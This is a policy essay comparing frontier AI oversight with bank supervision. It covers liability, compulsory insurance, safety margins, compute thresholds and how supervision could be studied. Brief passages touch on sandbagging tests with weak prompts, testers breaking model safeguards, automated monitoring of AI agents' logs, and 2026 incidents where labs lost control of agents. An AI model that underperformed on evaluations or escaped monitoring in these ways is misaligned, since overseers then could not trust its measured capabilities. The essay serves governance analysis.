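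Under liability, courts would measure harm that had already happened, so nobody would need to estimate a model's risk in advance. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that liability scales automatically with risk and lets companies choose the cheapest effective safeguards. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But it could try to avoid paying by disputing that its model caused the harm, or by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

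A developer could also lobby for an exemption. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would protect developers from lawsuits over harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, if they had published their safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was only careless might not have to pay. Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026) reports that a House Democrat has proposed the opposite in Congress, a bill to make suing developers easier.

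Strict liability could also be an expensive way to compensate people. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it would duplicate cover many victims already have, such as health insurance, and that customers would pay for this through higher prices. This objection is weaker for catastrophes, because existing policies almost always exclude losses from events such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

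One supporter of liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that liability doesn't solve the shortage of safety research. A developer that pays for such research shares the benefits with its competitors, so it has a reason to do too little.

### When a company can't pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, which caps the penalty *F* in the deterrence model and limits what liability can achieve. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $2.5 billion of harm on average (0.5% of $500 billion). But it would save the developer only $250 million (0.5% of $50 billion), so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't buy it.

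Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* adds that once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much larger the accident gets. The article proposes punitive damages, which exceed the harm done. Courts would have to impose them after smaller accidents, while the company could still pay.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the insurance researcher Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, and start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money if their investors stayed calm. Both have grown much larger since then, but a severe pandemic or a long power grid failure could cost far more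 than $20 billion.

The closest equivalent to bank capital would be proof of funds, such as a requirement to hold $20 billion in safe assets. Officials would need to check that the money belonged to the owners, because if a developer borrowed it, victims might have to compete with the lenders for it, and the owners would have no more to lose than before. Trout thinks a rule like this would waste most of the potential of compulsory insurance, because a rich developer may still be overconfident or rushing to beat its competitors.

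A proposal in Lawfare would instead make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't pay for, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. However, a careful developer might have to pay for damage caused by a reckless competitor, and competitors are unlikely to show each other their safety records willingly.

### Compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues for requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them choose their own auditors. An auditor may gain a client by approving a dangerous developer, but an insurer that approves one may have to pay for the damage.

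Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes a detailed version of this idea. Only a few developers at the frontier would need insurance, and only for specified catastrophes, but each would need at least about $2 billion of cover. Officials would check the amount, the exclusions and the insurer's financial strength. Trout would also ban "pure captives", insurance companies that a developer owns and that insure only the developer. Without this ban, he expects that the largest developers would insure themselves and that nobody independent would examine their risk.

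It isn't clear that anyone would sell this insurance. AI Central's *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, quotes an executive at the insurance broker Aon who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. But they can't price the risk that a fault in a widely used model leads to thousands of claims at once. Three large insurers have asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from standard policies.

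Trout also expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) and, if they didn't, force insurance companies to pool the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Trout cites studies of pollution insurance, which found that cover for small, frequent spills sometimes increased pollution or reduced it only slightly. Cover for large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, appeared to reduce harm. This supports his focus on catastrophes, although a storage tank is much easier to inspect than an AI developer.

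Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication, a second check at login, standard practice. But Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, draw the opposite lesson from the same industry. In Trout's summary of their argument, AI insurers would find it very hard to price a particular company's risk and would rely on crude measures such as its size. A careful developer might then pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Trout replies that crude prices could still discourage developers from deploying too much too soon, and that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks certain safeguards.

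An insurer's power to refuse cover is likely to influence developers more than the price it charges. If insurance costs 10% of the amount covered, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million a year. Even a 50% discount for good safety practices would save the hypothetical developer only $100 million a year, half of what it could gain by skipping tests on one model. But if the developer couldn't legally operate without insurance, being refused cover would be like losing a licence.

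### What nuclear insurance shows

In the early days of American nuclear power, no insurer would cover a plant. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on AI liability, explains how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 changed this by combining strict liability for reactor operators with private and public insurance, and with the federal government as a backstop.

The law also limits what operators have to pay. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the limit is the maximum insurance available to the industry. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout defends a similar limit for AI, arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. If a developer has $5 billion, victims of a $30 billion disaster can recover at most $5 billion. With a limit of $20 billion and compulsory insurance for that amount, they could recover $20 billion,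 and the victims or the public would bear the other $10 billion.

The nuclear industry also shows that insurers can monitor safety as well as pay claims. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants, and charges premiums that depend partly on the results. Trout attributes this effort partly to the company's monopoly on some compulsory cover, which lets it improve a customer's safety without the risk of losing that customer to a cheaper competitor.

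It is harder to show that these inspections made plants safer, because government inspectors also work at every plant. Neither the insurers' inspections nor the government's prevented the dangerous corrosion at Davis-Besse. Nuclear power is good evidence that a government can create an insurance market where none existed, but it is not an example of insurance working without government supervision.

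### Safety margins and reserved resources

A safety margin is meant to prevent harm, whereas insurance mainly pays for it. To keep a margin, a developer would strengthen its safeguards before its tests showed that a model was dangerous, in case the tests had underestimated it. Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in 2023, aimed for tests that would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better training methods) to reach the dangerous level.

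Officials could also set a margin in terms of test scores. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. If better prompts might add 10 points and further training before the next test might add 5, the developer should act when the model scores 45%. The developer could game this rule by testing with poor prompts or by persuading officials that the dangerous level is 70%. An independent evaluator would have to repeat the tests and question the assumptions behind the margin.

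A rule could also make developers reserve computing power or staff for safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and unnamed sources told Fortune that the team never received the promised amount. Officials could check a company's records of how its chips were used, but they would also have to decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, may make it both safer and easier to sell. Even research that clearly counts as safety work might not prevent any harm.

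Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, offers the most explicit translation of bank capital to AI. He would require more testing, more independent audits and slower deployment for riskier models that developers use internally. His measure of how much damage a model could do is

*effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R*

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach (how many systems and users it could affect). *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry. A model trained with 10^27 operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, would score 4 × 10^26. A second measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

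A third measure counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, and gives more weight to independent testers with better access. Mehta suggests, as an illustration, that an hour with full access to the model's internals could count five times as much as an hour of ordinary queries. Independent testers who spent 1,000 hours making ordinary queries would then earn the developer the same credit as 200 hours with full access.

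But the number of hours testers spend is a poor measure of what they achieve. UK AISI often needed only hours to break safeguards that had withstood a huge automated search by OpenAI. Mehta would discount repeated attacks on the same weaknesses, but somebody would have to judge which attacks were repeats. Scoring models relative to the industry's leader is also a problem, because if the leading model became twice as autonomous, every other model's autonomy score would halve without any of them becoming safer.

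Mehta expects developers to game his measures, as banks have done by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. The latest Basel rules limit this by setting a floor for a bank's risk-weighted assets at 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's own model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At 8%, that raises the equity it needs from $4 billion to $5.8 billion. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and would make developers disclose both the standard score and their own.

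He has not yet tested the scheme, and he acknowledges a more basic difficulty. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its equity, which gives auditors something to check, but AI capability has no such equation. Precise-looking scores could therefore give false assurance.

### Is a compute threshold like a leverage ratio?

Some AI rules already use a simple quantity, the amount of computation used in training, as a proxy for risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and that a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Like the leverage ratio, these thresholds leave little room for a company to argue that its activities are unusually safe.

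But a compute threshold only determines which developers have to follow a rule. It doesn't make them hold anything in reserve, and all the obligations apply once a developer crosses it. A developer could avoid them by stopping training just below 10^26 operations, much as banks offered 364-day credit lines to avoid the capital requirements on longer ones. A leverage ratio has no such threshold, because a bank needs more equity for every additional $100 of assets. An AI rule could work more like this if, for example, it required another month of outside testing each time the computing power used for training doubled.

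Training compute is also a worse measure of risk than a bank's total assets. A bank can't lose more on a loan than it lent, but training compute doesn't limit the harm a model can do. The threshold misses models such as o1-mini, which rely heavily on compute used after training.

A threshold is more useful for deciding which models officials should examine. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring developers to get approval before training and deploying large models, with a threshold as the first filter. A regulator would then set requirements for each model and check the results of experiments. The paper lists five main challenges for the proposal, including that the threshold may be inadequate.

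### Could these rules replace supervision?

Tarullo writes that capital and other rules for banks depend on good supervision to be effective, so they can't replace it. Silicon Valley Bank reported plenty of capital shortly before it failed. Each AI equivalent of a capital requirement would also leave something important for an inspector to check.

| Rule | What it measures | What an inspector would still have to check |
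|---|---|---|
| Proof of funds | Money available for victims | Whether the owners or lenders provided it |
| Strict liability | Harm that has happened | Whether the model caused it, and which company is responsible |
| Compulsory insurance | Amount of cover and its exclusions | Whether the insurer is independent and understands the risk |
| Safety margin | Distance between a test score and a dangerous level | Whether the test brought out the model's full ability |
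| Reserved resources | Computing power, staff or hours | Whether the work was really about safety |

An insurer could do some of this checking, but its losses are capped. If its policy covers $2 billion, it loses no more in a $200 billion disaster than in a $2 billion one. Like a developer that couldn't pay for the damage, it therefore has too little reason to pay for safeguards against the larger disaster. Trout also acknowledges that effective private regulation might discourage a government from building its own expertise.

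US senators have discussed combining inspections with a duty of care, a standard similar to liability. Under the proposal described in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions. The secretary could also send government auditors to test their products, so the government wouldn't have to take a developer's proof on trust. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and the measure had little chance of becoming law.

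Capital-style rules could help supervisors in return. Officials who are slow to act on their own judgment may find it easier to act when a developer loses its insurance or uses up its safety margin. Insurers' inspection reports could also help an agency with few examiners, if the law gave officials the right to read them.

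## Which findings from banking carry over to frontier AI?

Experience in banking gives good reason to expect that officials will find problems at frontier AI developers but fail to get some of them corrected. It also suggests, less certainly, that developers would take fewer risks under ordinary supervision than under none. The finding that closer supervision doesn't reduce a bank's profits probably won't carry over, because much of the benefit of an AI developer's caution goes to people outside the company.

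### Looking for the same cause

A finding from banking carries over if whatever caused it is also present in AI. Suppose a hospital introduces surprise hygiene inspections, and infections fall because staff wash their hands more often. The same inspections should work in a restaurant kitchen, where dirty hands spread disease too. They would do little in another hospital where the infections come from the water pipes, even though that hospital is much more like the first than the kitchen is.

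Mehta says governing frontier AI is at least structurally similar to the problem financial regulators faced after 2008, and that AI governance can borrow their methods "with explicit translation". A similar structure is a good reason to look for the same causes, but each one still needs checking.

### Losing the examiners

Savings banks in the Dallas district took more risks after most of their supervisors resigned, probably because their owners could leave most of the losses to the public insurance fund and the rules didn't account for how risky the new investments were. The savings banks could also move into new businesses quickly. Tarullo points out that money is the main input to everything a bank sells, so banks can do this faster than most companies.

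All of this applies to AI developers. The public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, no rule measures the risk directly, and a developer can quickly give an internal model new tools or permissions.

But AI developers face some pressure to manage risk that the savings banks did not. Insured depositors have little reason to ask what a bank does with their money, whereas a developer's investors are uninsured and its customers can leave. This pressure is much weaker, though, when the harm would fall on people who are neither investors nor customers.

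The supervisors in Dallas, including the staff borrowed in 1986, could also recognise a bad property loan. Officials who oversee AI developers have no comparable experience, and they can only restrain a developer from taking risks they recognise.

Officials' powers matter too. Kandrac and Schlusche explain that the savings bank industry had lobbied for examiners with little discretion, because it blamed examiners' judgments for needless failures in the Great Depression. AI officials who could only check whether a developer had filed the right documents would be more like those examiners than like the supervisors who resigned.

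The direction of the Dallas result therefore probably carries over, but there is no basis for predicting the size of the effect in AI.

### Less risk at no cost to profits

Banks that got more attention from the Federal Reserve had fewer bad loans and steadier earnings than similar banks, and were just as profitable. Liberty Street Economics' *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (2020) found that the closely supervised banks did better in downturns on home, commercial property and business loans, but not on consumer loans. The post suggests that supervisors' insights help less with consumer lending because it depends largely on credit scores.

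If that explanation is right, supervisors help most where a company has to use judgment. Deciding whether a model is ready for release is more like judging a business loan than reading a credit score, so AI supervisors could help too. However, the Federal Reserve's supervisors could draw on decades of experience with loans, and the study compared more supervisory attention with less in a system that already worked reasonably well.

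The effect on profits depends on who would have suffered the losses. Suppose supervisors persuade a bank to turn down some risky loans. The bank gives up $10 million in interest but avoids $12 million in losses, so it makes $2 million more. Now suppose they persuade an AI developer to delay a model by a month. The developer loses $100 million in profit, and the delay prevents an average of $1 billion in harm to other people. Society is much better off, but the developer will probably resist.

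Some precautions would pay for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to pause training after the incidents of 2026, so better control of their agents might have saved them money. In banking, *Bank Supervision*, a review of the research by Hirtle and Kovner, concludes that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking but finds less consensus on whether this comes at a cost. AI supervisors should expect to impose some costs on developers and be ready to justify them.

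### Strict and lenient officials

When state and federal examiners took turns examining the same American banks, the federal examiners downgraded ratings almost twice as often. The state examiners partly undid this by upgrading more often. Banks in states with more lenient examiners tended to fail more often. The two groups seem to have differed partly because they weighed the local economy differently. There was no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

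The exact mechanism that weakened strict bank examiners is absent in frontier AI. AI developers also answer to several authorities, but these don't take turns examining them, and none can cancel another's decisions. For example, the European Commission can fine a developer even if American testers approved its model.

A developer can still favour a lenient government, for example by releasing a model there first or giving its testers earlier access. Anthropic let UK AISI test Mythos before launch, while the EU waited months for access. Similarly, banks have sometimes been able to choose their regulator. Kandrac and Schlusche cite AIG, a giant insurance company that the federal regulator of savings banks supervised during the financial crisis. Governments also have reason to be lenient toward developers based in their own country, much as state examiners may have worried about local lending.

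Developers also face some pressure in the other direction. Training a separate model for each country would be very expensive, so a developer that improves a model to satisfy one strict government may sell the improved version everywhere. This happens only if the strict government's market is too valuable to leave. It is also more likely when the improvement comes from training than from a filter, which the developer can switch off in other countries.

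Banks can cross borders too, and governments responded by agreeing on minimum standards through the Basel Committee, which has no equivalent for AI yet. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, notes that the committee brings together authorities from 28 jurisdictions but leaves most regulation to national governments.

### Problems that nobody fixes

Supervisors had recorded serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank long before it failed. Credit Suisse, which collapsed the same month, is a similar case. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the Swiss regulator FINMA had expressed concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. FINMA said afterwards that it also needed stronger powers.

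The causes lie mostly in the agencies. Officials struggle to prove that a weakness will lead to disaster, and acting on it has immediate downsides for them. An AI agency would have both problems, and would probably find a weakness even harder to prove dangerous, because a bank supervisor can at least point to other banks that failed in the same way.

In one mild example from AI, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 although UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. But UK AISI couldn't have stopped the launch, so this doesn't show that officials with that power would have failed to use it.

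Supervisors' failure to act in time is the banking finding most likely to carry over to frontier AI. Having few developers might help, because an agency's leaders could follow each serious problem themselves, but FINMA did not act in time on Credit Suisse even though the bank was one of Switzerland's two largest.

### What bank supervisors have that AI supervisors lack

Banks fail often enough for supervisors to learn which weaknesses matter and for researchers to measure whether supervision helps. AI has no record of catastrophes. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing one, and supervision would halve that chance. The probability of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 61% without supervision and 78% with it, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence that supervision had worked.

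The Liberty Street Economics post found that the benefits of closer bank supervision appeared mainly in downturns. A study of AI supervision that covered only a calm period could therefore miss a real benefit.

Bank supervisors have agreed measures of risk, such as capital and the share of bad loans, that they can compare across banks. These measure the risk of failure only indirectly, but they are based on a long record of how loans have performed. No similar record links an AI model's test scores to actual harm.

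Bank supervisors have leverage because they can threaten to revoke a bank's charter or deposit insurance, and few banks could do without either. AI developers need neither, so Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests using access to advanced AI chips as leverage instead. Under this proposal, only developers that accepted oversight could accumulate enough chips to train a frontier model. Countries without an approved system of oversight could not import the chips, which would make it harder for developers to escape oversight by moving abroad.

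The supply of chips is unusually easy to control. Belfield writes that many steps in making them involve only one to three companies, whereas each good covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But the threat would be weaker against a developer that already owned enough chips. The plan would also work less well if, as Belfield acknowledges, spreading training across many sites or using better algorithms reduced the need for large concentrations of chips.

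*Who Can Say No?* proposes basing supervision on a contract instead. Its precedent is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and expelled those that failed. Statutory supervision later took over this role. Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another. A contract between AI developers would need to offer something just as hard to give up, such as access to cloud computing.

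Evidence from an examination can go out of date faster at an AI developer than at a bank. A bank's loans usually change gradually, but a developer can replace its whole model overnight. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of language models, explains that evidence about the old model doesn't carry over to the new one, even though the same rule still applies. It suggests testing for a property that persists across a provider's successive models, among other solutions. Examiners could similarly test a developer's procedure for approving releases, which may last longer than any one model. They would still have to test each new model, because a sound procedure can approve a dangerous one.

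Banks pay more than their supervisors, but the gap in pay and expertise is wider in frontier AI, where Wills describes the differences between developers and government as stark. He suggests that agencies can attract talented people by offering them public service and the authority to make decisions. UK AISI has recruited well without any regulatory powers, so authority may matter less to recruits than the work and a decent budget.

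### Reasons to supervise and reasons to expect success

The case for supervising AI developers rests on high stakes, fast change, opaque operations and the small number of companies. Wills notes that in aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where supervision is well established, companies also know more than their regulators. At 20 people per developer, a government could supervise five developers with a staff of 100.

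These features may explain why governments supervise banks and nuclear plants, but they don't show that supervision works there. Some make supervision harder. For example, if a company's operations are too opaque for its customers to understand, officials may not understand them either.

High stakes make it reasonable to try supervision on weaker evidence. Suppose it costs $100 million a year and, if it works, lowers the annual chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. It would then prevent an average of $250 million of harm a year, so it would be worth the money even with only a 50% chance of working. This calculation leaves out the delays that supervision might impose on useful products, and it doesn't compare supervision with other uses of the same money.

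Government checks for discrimination in banks' lending algorithms are a closer precedent for frontier AI audits than ordinary bank supervision. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) finds that strong supervision and examination can create the conditions for routine work inside companies that fundamentally shapes their efforts against discrimination. This suggests that officials can influence how a company manages a technical system as well as its loans. However, the companies' efforts did not fully prevent discrimination, and according to the paper, supervisors' priorities may change quickly with a new administration. Officials can also look for discrimination in millions of past lending decisions, but there are no past frontier AI catastrophes for them to study.

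### Could supervisors use AI themselves?

Tarullo thinks AI may be the best long-term hope for bank supervision. He imagines an agency-owned model that reads banks' financial data and communications, along with confidential supervisory files, and flags anything unusual. Human supervisors would have to investigate each flag and record what they decided, and their superiors would record whether they agreed. At first, a flag would only put an item on the supervisors' agenda, without any presumption that the bank had done something wrong.

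An AI model could raise unpopular concerns that supervisors might hold back to protect their careers. The written record would also show who had dismissed a warning. Documenting superiors' decisions may be the most useful part of the proposal, and Tarullo notes that agencies could start doing it without AI. Such a record might have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, where a model's warning seems to have been ignored.

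*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also argues that officials need to observe autonomous systems in operation, which is only practical with automation. According to the paper, the Mills Review recommended that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority develop a supervisory system that uses AI agents. An examiner assigned to a single firm could easily miss risks that arise because many firms rely on the same models and cloud providers, so such a system should look for those risks too.

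Automation would be even more useful at AI developers, whose agents produce far more logs than people can read, but officials would still have to check what it flags. Suppose a model checks a million logs, 100 of which show something serious. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, officials will get 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Spending half an hour on each would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. Doing this for five developers would occupy more than a third of the EU's AI safety unit.

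Tarullo's proposal also depends partly on a record of past failures, because he expects the model to improve as it learns which conditions at banks came before later problems. A model that monitors AI developers could learn from small incidents but would have no catastrophes to learn from. The agency might also have to build its system on a model from one of the companies it supervises. That model could share the blind spots of the models it checks, so the agency would want to use models from several developers and have people read a random sample of the logs that no model flagged.

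Tarullo admits that his suggestion is speculative and would take a long time to put into practice. For now, AI could help examiners decide where to look, but cutting the number of examiners because of it would be risky.

### How well each finding carries over

| Finding from banking | What probably caused it | Is the cause present in AI? | Confidence that it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing examiners raises risk under unchanged rules | Owners gain from risks that others pay for, and the rules don't capture those risks | Yes, but officials may not recognise the risks | Moderate for the direction, low for the size |
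| More attention lowers risk | Supervisors improve decisions that require judgment | Partly, because AI supervisors have little experience | Low to moderate |
| More attention doesn't lower profits | The bank itself avoids the losses | Mostly not, because others would suffer most of the harm | Low |
| Lenient examiners weaken strict ones | One examiner can undo another's work | Not in the same form, but developers can favour lenient governments | Moderate |
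| Examiners see problems but don't get them fixed | Proof is difficult, and acting has immediate costs for officials | Yes, and proof is probably harder | High |

### How to get direct evidence

Governments could replace some of these judgments with evidence by planning studies and taking the first measurements before they begin regular examinations. They can't wait for catastrophes, so they would have to measure things like how long an independent team takes to break a model's safeguards, or how many internal agents run without monitoring.

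With so few developers, a study's design strongly affects how well it can rule out luck. If officials picked three of six developers at random to examine, there would be only 20 possible selections. Even if all three examined developers did better than all the others, the chance of that result arising by luck would be 1 in 20. Officials could instead examine all six but start at different times, in random order. There are 720 possible orders, so if the improvements followed the actual order better than any other, luck would be a much less plausible explanation. This design would also be easier to defend because every developer would be examined.

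Once examinations are under way, officials could randomise the timing of some extra ones. If each of six developers had a 50% chance of an extra examination every quarter, three years would provide 72 observations, about half of them with an extra examination. Officials should still be free to examine a developer whenever they are worried. The study could underestimate the benefit, because the possibility of an examination might make developers more careful in every quarter. Comparing the results with the first measurements would help to reveal this.

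Some methods used to study banks would be harder to copy. Researchers have compared banks just above and just below the size at which examinations become more frequent, but there are too few AI developers for such a comparison. Rotating examiners is more promising. Two teams could take turns at each developer, and researchers could check whether one team was consistently more lenient and whether developers put off fixing problems until the stricter team returned.

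Researchers could use a much larger sample to study the failure to correct problems, because each developer may have dozens of them. Officials would deal with the most urgent problems immediately and leave them out of the study. They would randomly assign half of the rest to a fixed deadline, after which an uncorrected problem would automatically go to the company's board and the head of the agency. For the other half, examiners would decide when to escalate. If six developers had 30 such problems each, researchers could compare how many of the 90 problems with a fixed deadline and the 90 without one the companies had fixed after six months.
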